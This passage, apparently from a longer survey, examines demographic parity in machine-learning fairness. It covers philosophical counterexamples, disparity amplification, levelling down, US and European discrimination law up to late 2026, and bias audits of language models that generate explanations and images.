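Hertweck and colleagues conclude that the unequal rates are perfectly fair. No other policy would be better for any individual, so nobody has even a weak complaint. This makes the case stronger than the general objection that parity rules out perfect prediction. That objection requires weighing people's interests against each other, because when a lender gives up accuracy, some people gain loans and others lose them. The argument is not utilitarian either, since it doesn't require anyone to accept a loss for the sake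 of a larger total.

One objection to the example is that it assumes perfect prediction, which may be impossible. But a general moral rule has to give the right answer in imaginary cases too, and doctors often treat near-perfect tests as if they were perfect. Another objection is that the example is peculiar, but one counterexample is enough to refute a general rule.

A more serious objection is that the therapy harms people who do not need it, whereas parity usually concerns things everybody wants. Hertweck and colleagues reply that many familiar decisions are not good for everyone who receives them. A student may struggle at a university that is too demanding, and a prisoner released on parole may reoffend and return to prison with a worse record.

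*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) supports this reply with a case that does not depend on perfect prediction. A treatment with side effects is, on average, less suitable for members of a minority, but no patient knows in advance how it will turn out for them. To equalise treatment rates, doctors would have to treat more of the minority, fewer of the majority, or both. Both groups could end up worse off than if doctors had ignored parity, because demographic parity implicitly gives every positive decision the same value, whatever happens to the person afterwards.

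Still, applicants for loans and jobs usually want them and would accept the risk of failure, while no healthy patient wants a therapy that would only give them migraines. The counterexample therefore refutes the rule as Hertweck and colleagues state it, but not a narrower rule about things that all applicants have reason to want. The green group still has a complaint about poverty and dirty air, but equal treatment rates would reduce neither.

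### Rescue from a flood

The other counterexample is meant to show that parity can be right even without injustice or measurement bias. After a flood, a model decides where to send rescue drones. A drone is more likely to find and save people in the densely populated city than in the suburbs. Most city residents belong to the orange group, and most suburban residents belong to the green group. If the model maximises the number of lives saved, an orange person's chance of rescue might be ten times as high as a green person's.

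Hertweck and colleagues remove every condition that could justify parity under the rule. The groups need not have equal potential, because people may be born with a disposition to live in one place or the other. Nobody is pressured to live anywhere in particular. The groups live apart only because each has a mild, innate preference for its own company, which is enough to produce segregation over time. Hertweck and colleagues still think parity is morally required, because everyone needs rescue equally and no one should have a lower chance of survival for living in a less crowded area.

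The obvious objection is that more people will die. Suppose, for simplicity, that everyone in the city is orange and everyone in the suburbs is green. Each group has 1,000 stranded people, and there are 300 drones in total. A drone saves an average of two people in the city and one in the suburbs.

| Policy | Drones to city / suburbs | Orange people saved | Green people saved | Total saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
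| Save the most lives | 300 / 0 | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Equal numbers of drones | 150 / 150 | 300 | 150 | 450 |
| Equal chances of rescue | 100 / 200 | 200 | 200 | 400 |

Here, giving both groups equal chances of rescue means 200 fewer people are saved. Hertweck and colleagues answer that we should expect fairness to conflict with total benefit if fairness is a separate moral concern. They recommend a compromise that rescues the two groups more evenly without fully equalising their chances. They admit that this example is less robust than the one about prenatal therapy, which seems right, since many people would save the 600.

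Someone who shares the intuition might still doubt that it supports demographic parity. If the decision is where to send a drone, equal selection rates correspond to the middle row, where orange people are still twice as likely to survive. The argument from equal need supports the bottom row, which equalises the results of the decisions rather than the selection rates.

The argument also relies on the intuition that each person should have a fair chance. Any orange people living in the suburbs would have the same complaint as their green neighbours. Equal rates between groups follow if everyone gets an equal chance, but they can also occur when many people get no chance. For example, if enough green people lived in the city, the drones could save equal shares of both groups without ever visiting the suburbs.

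### Limiting the gap instead of removing it

Parity is an extreme response if the groups really differ but the records exaggerate the difference. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, propose a weaker requirement. Let Y′ be the real outcome, which belongs to the construct space, as opposed to the recorded outcome Y. For yes-or-no decisions, a model exhibits *disparity amplification* if

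|P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0)| > |P(Y′ = 1 | A = 1) − P(Y′ = 1 | A = 0)|

In words, the condition is that the parity gap is larger than the real difference between the groups. If 60% of group 1 and 50% of group 0 would actually repay, the lender may have a parity gap of up to 10 points, even if its records show a difference of 20 points.

Which criterion prevents amplification depends on the worldview. If the groups are really equal, any gap in the model's rates is amplification, so only a model that satisfies parity avoids it. If the records are accurate, equalized odds is enough, because the parity gap then cannot exceed the difference in base rates. But if the records are wrong, a model that satisfies equalized odds can still amplify the real difference between the groups.

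Yeom and Tschantz prove that predictive parity sets no limit on amplification under either worldview. Calibrated scores can also cause amplification once a lender applies a threshold. If the original lender knew only each applicant's group, it could give everyone in group 1 a score of 0.6 and everyone in group 0 a score of 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 would turn that 20-point difference in scores into a 100-point gap in approval rates. Binns had matched "what you see is what you get" with calibration, and this result is a reason to match it with equalized odds instead.

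If the groups are not really equal, the limit on accuracy under parity described earlier also applies to predicting the real outcomes. Yeom and Tschantz think neither worldview is likely to be exactly true, so they define a family of intermediate worldviews, with a parameter for how biased the records are against one group, and a corresponding test.

The main difficulty is that Y′ is usually unobservable. Yeom and Tschantz accept that this can make amplification untestable, and offer the idea as a way to choose between testable criteria. They also want developers to investigate when a test fails, because forcing the numbers to match would leave the cause unaddressed and might introduce another kind of discrimination.

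As they acknowledge, avoiding amplification does not guarantee fairness. Amplifying a difference that benefits an oppressed group may sometimes be fair. Their formula also does not account for the direction of the gap. If 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0 would repay, a lender that approved 40% of group 1 and 60% of group 0 would still satisfy the formula.

For the moral argument about unjust upbringing, the definition of Y′ matters most. If Y′ is actual repayment, a gap caused entirely by past discrimination is acceptable as long as the lender does not enlarge it. Yeom and Tschantz suggest that Y′ can sometimes take history into account, for example by measuring how likely people would have been to repay without the discrimination. But defining Y′ this way requires settling the argument about justice first, because the definition depends on the answer.

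### Levelling down

Even a good argument for parity doesn't settle how to reach it. Equal rates can be anything from 0% to 100%, as Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell point out in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023). One way to reach parity is *levelling down*, which means reducing an inequality by making the better-off group worse off without helping anyone else. The lender with perfect predictions would level down by cutting group 1's selection rate to 40%, which was its cheapest way to reach parity when defaults were costly.

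Philosophers raise this problem as an objection to *strict egalitarianism*, the view that only equality matters in distributing things. A government could equalise access to public housing by abolishing public housing, and a strict egalitarian would have to call the result an improvement. Many people find this absurd because they think a change that is better for no one cannot make things better. Most egalitarians are pluralists, who care about welfare as well as equality. They can regard the new equality as good in one respect and still oppose the change overall.

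Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that researchers have adopted strict egalitarianism by default because they measure fairness only as a gap between groups. They ran the introductory example from Fairlearn, a popular fairness toolkit, with somewhat more complex models than the original. When they enforced demographic parity on the Adult income data, women's selection rate rose and men's fell. The smaller gap alone would not show that men's rate had fallen.

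Lowering one group's rate may be necessary to help the other group, in which case it is not levelling down. If a lender has money for 1,000 loans, it can reach parity only by moving 100 loans from group 1 to group 0. This redistribution needs its own justification, but it does benefit group 0. If the lender has money for 1,200 loans, it could approve 60% of each group without taking a loan from anyone. Mittelstadt and colleagues complain that the usual fairness reports do not let readers tell these situations apart.

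Levelling down is a danger for other criteria too. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe a hypothetical system for predicting lung cancer that misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Developers improve its predictions for Black patients as far as they can, but a difference remains. They could remove it by changing some white patients' labels from high risk to low risk. The system would then satisfy equal opportunity, but it would miss more cancers in white patients without making any Black patient safer. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite computer vision research in which most fairness methods reduced the average rate of correct detection in every group.

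Levelling down can have indirect benefits, though. Some American colleges spend so much on prestigious men's sports that they could not afford to spend as much on women's, so fairness may require spending less on men's. Levelling down can also be a form of protest. In Benton County, Oregon, officials responded to a lawsuit against same-sex marriage by refusing to issue marriage licences to anyone until the state's law was settled. They meant the refusal to be temporary and to hasten equal marriage rights.

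Jackson, Mississippi, levelled down for the opposite purpose. When it had to desegregate its public swimming pools, it closed them all. Black and white residents then had equal access to public pools, but the closure expressed contempt for Black residents and left them without a public pool. The contrast with Benton County shows that equal rates alone cannot justify levelling down. The justification also depends on what the decision-maker is trying to achieve. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that a developer might deliberately make a model worse for an advantaged group, to stop a company from using it until it works well for everyone. But they find that people who enforce fairness criteria on models rarely address what they are trying to achieve.

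*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) replies differently, arguing that group criteria can serve as checks for structural injustice between groups without being complete theories of who should get what. On this view, the fact that someone could satisfy the criteria in a harmful way is no objection to them. Mittelstadt and colleagues also accept parity as a warning sign, so the remaining dispute is about using it as a target.

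According to the same work, replacing equality with another theory of justice does not remove the danger. *Sufficientarians*, for example, want everyone to have enough. A group criterion based on this view might require that the same share of each group have enough. If the shares are 70% and 50%, a policy that lowers both to 45% satisfies the criterion.

### Minimum rates

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose to *level up* by setting a minimum for every group instead of requiring equality. For selection rates, a lender might have to approve at least half of each group. A lender with perfect predictions would then raise group 0's rate from 40% to 50% and leave group 1's at 60%. Cutting group 1's rate would not help the lender meet the requirement.

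They tested this on the Adult data. As they raised the minimum, women's selection rate climbed until it reached men's, after which both rose together. This achieved parity without lowering men's rate, but it cost more accuracy than the usual method. In a cheaper version, they raised women's rate only as far as ordinary parity would have raised it and left men's rate alone. Women did as well as they would have done under ordinary parity and men did better, but a gap remained. Anyone who prefers ordinary parity to this result has to explain what is gained by lowering men's rate. (These results come from the data used to train the models, because results on new data were noisier.)

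Like parity, minimum rates wrongly count every approval as a benefit. If the perfect lender raises group 0's rate to 60%, all 200 new borrowers will default, and some may end up worse off than if the lender had refused them. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* instead recommends a *maximin* approach, which makes the worse-off group as well off as possible and counts the consequences of each decision for the people who receive it. Under this approach, the lender would first have to find out how defaulting affects borrowers.

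## Equal selection rates in discrimination law

American and European discrimination law both treat unequal selection rates as a reason to investigate. Neither treats every link to a protected attribute as unfair, because a lender or employer can defend a gap by justifying the practice that produced it. Much of the legal argument is about how strong that justification has to be.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

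American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating people worse because of a protected attribute, as when a lender subtracts points from everyone in group 0. *Disparate impact* means that a neutral-looking practice, such as a test everybody takes, excludes more of one group than another, intentionally or not. Plečko and Bareinboim associate disparate treatment with the direct causal path from the attribute to the decision, and disparate impact with the indirect paths.

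The Supreme Court brought disparate impact into employment law in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intention to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that the requirements were unlawful even without it. The Court objected to "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers", so the unequal rates mattered because they came from requirements that were not significantly related to job performance.

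In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that a neutral law does not violate the Constitution simply because it affects one race more than another. Disparate-impact claims therefore depend on statutes, and the one for employment is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

### The three steps of a claim

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out how a claim proceeds. (The office is the part of the Justice Department that gives legal opinions to the rest of the government.)

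1. **Disparity:** the claimant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. **Business necessity:** the employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. **Alternative:** if the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

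Suppose a warehouse hires only people who can lift 50 kg, and 60% of male applicants but only 40% of female applicants pass the test. Women who sue can point to the test as the cause of the gap, and the employer can reply that the work involves lifting heavy boxes. If no box weighs more than 30 kg, the women can propose a 30 kg test, which 90% of the men and 80% of the women would pass. The employer would have to adopt the new test or lose the case. It could keep the remaining gap of 10 percentage points because the job requires that much strength, but under demographic parity that gap would also be unfair.

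The business-necessity defence resembles the choice of an accepted variable in conditional demographic parity, and causal researchers borrow its name for the set of paths that are allowed to influence a decision. However, a court judges a practice rather than a variable. Strength is a legitimate criterion for selecting warehouse workers, but that doesn't justify requiring applicants to lift 50 kg.

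The claimant also has to identify the specific practice being challenged. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the cannery workers at an Alaskan salmon company were mostly non-white and the other workers mostly white. The Supreme Court held that this comparison was not enough to establish a case, because many innocent causes can produce an imbalance. It warned that if statistics alone were enough, many employers would have no practical option except racial quotas. The Court also required claimants to prove that a practice lacked a business justification. Congress reversed that rule in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 but kept the requirement to identify a specific practice.

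Title VII also states that it does not require preferential treatment to correct a statistical imbalance. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court extended disparate impact to housing but warned that liability based only on a statistical disparity would raise "serious constitutional questions". Courts would therefore be unlikely to uphold a US statute that simply required demographic parity by race.

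### The four-fifths rule

Title VII doesn't specify how large a disparity has to be to show disparate impact. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The guidelines include the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb under which agencies generally treat a group's selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact.

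An employer that hires 60% of applicants from group 1 and 40% from group 0 has a selection-rate ratio of 40/60, or about 0.67, which is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. To reach 0.8, it could raise group 0's rate to 48% or cut group 1's to 50%. Hertweck and colleagues describe the rule as essentially demographic parity with some leeway.

The rule would also flag the imperfect lending model that satisfied equalized odds if it were used for hiring instead, because its selection rates of 56% and 44% give a ratio of 0.79.

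Like other measures of a gap, the ratio is unreliable when few people apply. A gap can also pass even when chance could hardly explain it. For example, an employer that hires 50% of 100,000 men and 41% of 100,000 women has a passing ratio of 0.82.

Software developers have turned the four-fifths rule of thumb into a target. According to Hertweck and colleagues, the online demo of AI Fairness 360 counts demographic parity as fulfilled when the ratio of selection rates passes the rule. The hiring vendors mentioned earlier similarly treat it as a hard constraint. This is understandable, because a computer can easily check a ratio, whereas showing business necessity requires evidence about the job.

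A model with a selection-rate ratio of 0.81 may still rank applicants by something irrelevant to the work, and one with a ratio of 0.67 may be lawful. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, asks whether a screening device measures what the job requires, and considers this question as relevant to AI tools as it was to older tests. A vendor that adjusts a model until its ratio reaches 0.8 hasn't shown that the model measures what the job requires.

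The Guidelines require an employer whose procedure has a disparate impact to *validate* it, and recognise three kinds of evidence:

- **Criterion-related validity:** results of the procedure predict or correlate with important elements of work behaviour.
- **Content validity:** the procedure represents important parts of the job, as a typing test does for a typist.
- **Construct validity:** the procedure measures a characteristic that is important for success in the job.

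For a model trained to predict performance, a strong correlation between its predictions and the outcome Y is good evidence of criterion-related validity only if Y records later performance at work, not managers' past hiring decisions.

### Correcting rates by group

A developer who closes a gap in selection rates with separate thresholds treats people differently because of their group. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or to use different cut-off scores, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This rules out group thresholds and quantile matching, the most direct ways to impose demographic parity on such tests.

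*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) shows that an employer can also break the law by discarding test results, even if it changes nobody's score. New Haven, Connecticut, used examinations to choose firefighters for promotion. On the captain's examination, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of Black candidates and the same share of Hispanic candidates, a ratio of 0.59, far below four-fifths. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit, and firefighters who had done well sued.

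The Supreme Court ruled against the city, holding that discarding the results because of race was disparate treatment. The city could defend that decision only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact. The low ratio did not provide that basis, because the city would have been liable only if the examinations were not job related or if it had refused an equally good alternative. An employer can therefore violate Title VII by treating the four-fifths rule as a target.

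The judgment still lets employers consider, before they give a test, how to design it so that every group has a fair opportunity. This seems to allow a developer to compare several models before using any of them. If two models predict performance equally well, choosing the one with the smaller gap in selection rates gives claimants what they could demand at the step that considers alternatives.

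The Office of Legal Counsel takes a stricter view, arguing that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On this view, a penalty during training would be no safer legally than group thresholds, even if the finished model did not take race as an input. Lipton and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about such models with a different argument.

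*Ricci* did not settle whether the disparate-impact provisions are compatible with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Justice Antonin Scalia predicted in that case that the "war" between the two would come sooner or later, as the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) recalls. The US government took a side on this question in 2025 and 2026.

### The American position in December 2026

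President Trump's April 2025 executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and directs all agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The order describes this liability as a "near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination where outcomes differ in certain circumstances.

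This description fits demographic parity better than it fits the three-step claim, in which an employer can justify a gap. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order* accuses the administration of fundamentally misunderstanding the law. The order's complaint that fear of liability pushes businesses into racial balancing is stronger. Some vendors treat the four-fifths rule as a hard constraint, which is some evidence that this fear can lead companies to treat a warning sign as a target.

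Federal agencies have since withdrawn many of their rules and stopped much of their enforcement:

- **Justice Department:** in December 2025 it published a rule removing disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers recipients of federal money.
- **Education Department:** it rescinded its own disparate-impact rule in July 2026, as ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports. It will no longer treat a school policy that harms one group more as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional.
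- **Federal Trade Commission:** it ended disparate-impact enforcement in August 2026, according to Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.
- **Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB):** Berry counts this regulator of consumer lending among the agencies that will not enforce disparate impact. It has also eliminated or narrowed three protections in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from lawyers for the plaintiffs, announces a challenge to these changes in October 2026. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that it was the second such lawsuit.
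- **EEOC:** in October 2026 it voted to rescind guidance from 2012 on how employers should use criminal records, as Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, reports. It has also rescinded decades-old guidance on voluntary affirmative action, according to Law360's *EEOC Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative Action Guidance*.

In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC that the 1978 Guidelines, though still in effect, were unconstitutional. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to review, which would rescind decades-old hiring guidelines.

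The opinion would make all three steps harder for claimants:

- **Disparity:** they would have to show from the start of a case that a specific practice caused the gap. The office complains that the Guidelines make employers look for the cause themselves.
- **Business necessity:** the employer would have to show only that the practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and high-school graduation requirements would presumptively qualify, without the validation studies that the Guidelines demand.
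- **Alternative:** claimants would have to prove that their alternative works just as well, including its cost. If that is reasonably debatable, the employer would win.

In the warehouse example, the employer could argue that a 50 kg test is helpful because stronger workers tire less. The women would then have to prove that a 30 kg test selects equally good workers at no greater cost, which would be much harder than showing that no box weighs more than 30 kg.

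The Justice Department announced that employers who use tests of this general kind would not violate Title VII just because groups get different results. EEOC chair Andrea Lucas welcomed the opinion.

The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion treats disparate impact as a way to detect hidden intentional discrimination, so a gap in selection rates matters only if the circumstances make such an intention likely. This departs from *Griggs*, in which the Supreme Court objected to unnecessary barriers whatever the employer intended. Neither view makes a gap unlawful in itself.

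*Griggs* is hard to reconcile with the opinion, because the Court struck down a high-school requirement and an intelligence test, and the office now presumes both kinds of requirement to be job related. The office replies that the case involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination. The company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. This may explain why the company lost, but it isn't the reason the Court gave. Still, the current Court might agree with the office. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), it read part of the Voting Rights Act as imposing liability only when there is a strong inference of intentional discrimination.

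The opinion does not amend Title VII or abolish private or state-law claims, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. However, states may not be able to keep their own disparate-impact rules for long, because Trump's order also instructs the Attorney General to determine whether federal law overrides those rules or whether they have constitutional defects.

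Applicants may therefore sue an employer for disparate impact if it ignores a large gap in selection rates, while other applicants or the federal government may accuse it of disparate treatment if it closes the gap by considering race. The safest course is probably to find out why the gap exists and use a selection method backed by clear evidence that it measures ability to do the job.

Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports* describes a proposal to stop requiring employers to report their workers' demographics, a change that may make it harder for outsiders to find gaps between groups. The reports cover employees, not all applicants, so they don't give selection rates, but regulators can use them to decide which employers to examine. Measuring a parity gap takes very little data, but it does require a record of who belongs to which group.

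### Indirect discrimination in Europe

The closest European equivalent of disparate impact is *indirect discrimination*. Under the European Union's Race Equality Directive of 2000, it occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put people of a racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. The practice is allowed if it has *objective justification*, meaning that it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

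The directive refers to what a practice "would" do, so a claimant need not wait for statistics about its actual effects. The directive sets no numerical threshold like four-fifths, and it lets countries decide whether claimants may use statistical evidence. Wachter and colleagues designed conditional demographic disparity as a measure courts could use for this purpose.

The European claim differs from the American one mainly in who has to address alternatives. In the United States, the claimant has to show that a less discriminatory practice would work. In Europe, once the claimant has established facts that suggest discrimination, the decision-maker has to prove that there was none. A decision-maker that relies on objective justification has to show that its practice is necessary, which it can hardly do if a less harmful one would achieve the same aim.

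The European warehouse would therefore have to explain why a 30 kg test was not enough. This is much harder than showing that a 50 kg test is convenient or helpful. But if the employer could prove that the job required 50 kg, the unequal pass rates would be lawful in Europe too.

### Risk profiling in the Netherlands

Dutch officials use a measure very close to demographic parity to assess risk profiling, the use of personal characteristics to decide whom to investigate. In 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights published a framework for assessing whether profiling discriminates by race or nationality. According to Bargh and colleagues, when profiling selects people for closer investigation, the framework requires assessors to examine *demographic population representativity* as part of evaluating indirect discrimination.

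A profile satisfies this measure if each group's share of the people selected equals its share of the relevant population. Suppose 10,000 students receive a government grant, 2,000 of them from group 0, and officials select 500 students for investigation. Group 0 makes up 20% of the students, so the profile satisfies the measure if 100 of the 500 come from group 0. The selection rates are then 100 out of 2,000 and 400 out of 8,000, or 5% in both groups.

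Bargh and colleagues prove that representativity and demographic parity are always equivalent. If the groups have N₁ and N₀ members and selection rates q₁ and q₀, representativity requires

q₁N₁ / (q₁N₁ + q₀N₀) = N₁ / (N₁ + N₀)

When both groups have members and somebody is selected, this simplifies to q₁ = q₀. If 200 of the 500 students came from group 0, the rates would be 10% and 3.75%. Selection is a burden here, so the group with the higher rate would be disadvantaged.

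The measure is practical here because officials can always count whom they selected. They can't easily calculate error rates, because they usually learn whether students broke the rules only for the students they investigate. An assessment of Dutch student grants used the measure, and researchers have applied it to the overrepresentation of minorities in the Dutch criminal justice system.

However, equal rates of investigation can hide unequal treatment of innocent people. Suppose that 80 students in each group have broken the rules, and that the profile finds all of them. If officials select 100 students from group 0 and 400 from group 1, they investigate these innocent students:

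| | Innocent students | Innocent students investigated | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 1,920 | 20 | 1% |
| Group 1 | 7,920 | 320 | 4% |

The profile satisfies the Dutch measure, but an innocent student in group 1 is about four times as likely to face investigation. Bargh and colleagues criticise the framework for recommending demographic parity without explicitly mentioning error rates. They also warn against assessing a profile only during training and testing, because base rates may differ among the people officials later apply it to.

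Officials could estimate those base rates by also investigating a small random sample from each group. The estimates would help them interpret the parity gap and, if the profile selected one group more often, provide evidence for or against an objective justification.

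## Demographic parity for systems that generate text and images

A lender's model answers yes or no, so its approval rate for each group is easy to calculate. A language model might instead write the letters explaining why the lender refused loans. Demographic parity for whole letters would require the exact text to have the same distribution in both groups. This would be impractical to check, because hardly any two letters are identical, and undesirable, because a good letter discusses the applicant's own circumstances. Researchers therefore compare the groups on something they can measure, such as the letters' length or tone. A system can satisfy parity on one measure and fail it on another.

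Pictures raise a further problem. If someone asks for a picture of a doctor, there is no applicant, and nobody has a protected attribute until the system has produced a person who appears to have one. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated?*, point out that the usual group criteria assume attributes on the input side. So there are two separate questions:

- **Input side:** does the system treat people differently by group? These people may be its users or people it writes about. They belong to groups before it produces anything, so parity applies much as it does to loans.
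- **Output side:** which groups appear among the people it depicts? Parity doesn't answer this, because it compares how a system treats existing groups.

### Swapping names

The usual input-side test is to change a name or a stated group, keep everything else the same, and check whether the output changes. This detects the direct influence of the attribute. Comparing outputs for real members of each group also includes differences that come from their other features.

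Suppose the lender's letters suggest a smaller loan to every refused applicant with at least five years of credit history. If 60% of those refused in group 1 have such a history and 40% in group 0 do, the letters have a parity gap of 20 percentage points. A swap test detects no unequal treatment, because changing an applicant's group never changes the letter. If the lender required only four years from group 0, the gap might close, but the swap test would detect unequal treatment.

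A name is an imperfect stand-in for a group. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which uses name swaps to test AI agents, acknowledges that names also signal social class and familiarity, and that no name-based test can fully separate these from race. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that sort emergency patients by urgency, partly addresses this by making several changes to the patient description. One changes "Keisha, 59-year-old female" to "Keisha, 59-year-old male". Another changes Keisha to Aaliyah, also a Black woman's name, which shows how much the name itself matters when the group stays the same. A third removes name and gender but keeps age.

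Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt, so a swap test needs a measure of ordinary variation. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) compares the effect of swapping with this variation for decisions about strong opioids. When names indicated the patient's group, the small model Gemma 3 gave different decisions in 7.6% of swapped pairs and in 8.3% of pairs where the patient was unchanged. In three other small models, swapping also changed the decision no more often than chance variation did. These results don't rule out a small influence, because only the swapped pairs shared a random seed, which tends to make answers more alike.

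Without such a baseline, a swap test can find bias almost anywhere. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) compared 400 pairs of explanations and found highly significant differences on all eight measures, including length and tone. But it tested whether the absolute size of each difference was typically above zero. Absolute sizes are never negative, so even harmless rewording would produce a significant result. The signed differences are more informative. Explanations for women were 17 words longer on average than those for men, while those for racial minorities were only 2 words shorter than those for white people, a difference that was not significant.

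*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) studies fairness towards users, who may write their own CVs more often than they screen other people's. ChatGPT can remember a user's name, so researchers can check whether the name affects its answers. Conversations are harder to test than single answers because researchers cannot replay a whole chat under another name. A different first answer might have led the user to write something else. OpenAI includes a first-person fairness evaluation in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, which it released in 2026.

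### Five comparisons of model-written explanations

In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (November 2026), Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens used both swaps and comparisons of real groups. They trained prediction models on data about German borrowers, Saudi employees, Portuguese school students and American law students, leaving out the protected attributes. From each dataset they took 100 people with an unfavourable prediction, such as a refusal of credit. Five language models then explained each decision to the person concerned, using that person's profile and the three features that contributed most to the prediction.

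Each language model wrote three kinds of explanation: one with the person's true protected attributes in the prompt, one without them, and one with a single attribute swapped. This allowed five comparisons:

| Disparity | What they compared | What can cause a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Real groups, with attributes shown | Attributes or other features |
| Indirect | Real groups, with attributes hidden | Other features |
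| Disclosure | The same people, with attributes shown and hidden | Showing the attributes |
| Direct | The same people, with a true and a swapped attribute | The attribute's value |
| Value | People from different groups, with the same attributes shown | Other features |

Demographic parity forbids the total disparity, and a swap test detects the direct disparity. These five disparities are separate comparisons, so they do not add up to a total as the three parts of the lender's gap do.

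Van den Bulck and colleagues found 59 significant disparities: 19 in whether explanations were accurate, 34 in which features they mentioned, and 6 in tone. They corrected for multiple testing within each of hundreds of small batches of tests, not across the whole study, so some of the 59 are probably due to chance.

The disparities in accuracy came mainly from people's other features. In the Saudi data, having one to five years of experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini presented it as a drawback in 37 of 39 cases. This much experience was found in 53% of women and 26% of men, so GPT-4o mini correctly described the direction of the most important feature for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Younger employees had the same problem, and relabelling them as older made almost no difference, so a swap test alone would have missed the disparity.

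Disparities in content and tone came mostly from the protected attribute itself. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained rejections from law school, it told 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white applicants that attributes such as race had played no part. Relabelling the non-white applicants as white reduced the first figure to 10%. Explanations were limited to 250 words, so this disclaimer could take space from other information. Besides the three main features, explanations for non-white applicants covered 15% of the remaining features when the prompt gave their race and 28% when it did not. In the school data, GPT-4.1 wrote less positively to boys than to girls, and relabelling girls as boys removed the difference.

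Some of the differences seem fair. Language models mentioned law applicants' undergraduate grades more often when the grades were good, and women more often had good grades, so the models mentioned women's grades more often. Van den Bulck and colleagues suggest that differences due to a person's other features can be legitimate, while those due to the group label alone generally are not. Demographic parity would count both as unfair. But the mistakes about experience also came from people's other features, and they are not legitimate, because the explanations are false regardless of which group receives them more often.

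Hiding the attributes removed most of the disparities in content and tone but not those in accuracy. With GPT-4o mini, hiding them even reduced accuracy for Saudi women, from 96% of stated feature values correct to 84%. Only the two most expensive models had no significant disparity between groups when the attributes were hidden, though 100 people per dataset are too few to rule out small disparities.

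### Who should appear as "a doctor"?

Judging a system's outputs first requires choosing a figure to compare them with. Zheng and colleagues asked six language models to invent a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each. Women made up 77% to 100% of the characters, depending on the model. Women are 33.0% of real US chief executives and 49.8% of US residents, and an equal split would make them 50.0%. The models exceeded all three figures, but the size of any error depends on which figure should be the target.

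The choice matters more for groups of unequal size. Suppose a country has three ethnic groups, X, Y and Z, with 70%, 20% and 10% of the residents but 80%, 15% and 5% of the doctors. If a system produces 300 pictures of "a doctor", the candidate targets are:

| Target | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Population shares | 210 | 60 | 30 |
| Occupational shares | 240 | 45 | 15 |

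We can imagine that a system asked to portray doctors selects them from real people. If each group's share of the portrayed doctors matches its share of the population, the system satisfies demographic parity among residents. If it matches the group's share of current doctors, the system satisfies demographic parity among current doctors. Requiring equal shares for every group is instead a quota.

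**Equal shares** treat individuals very unequally, despite looking neutral. Each resident in Z gets seven times as much representation as each resident in X. The target also depends on how officials draw the categories. If they split Y into two groups, each of the four groups would get 75 pictures, and the people formerly in Y would go from 100 pictures to 150 without having changed at all.

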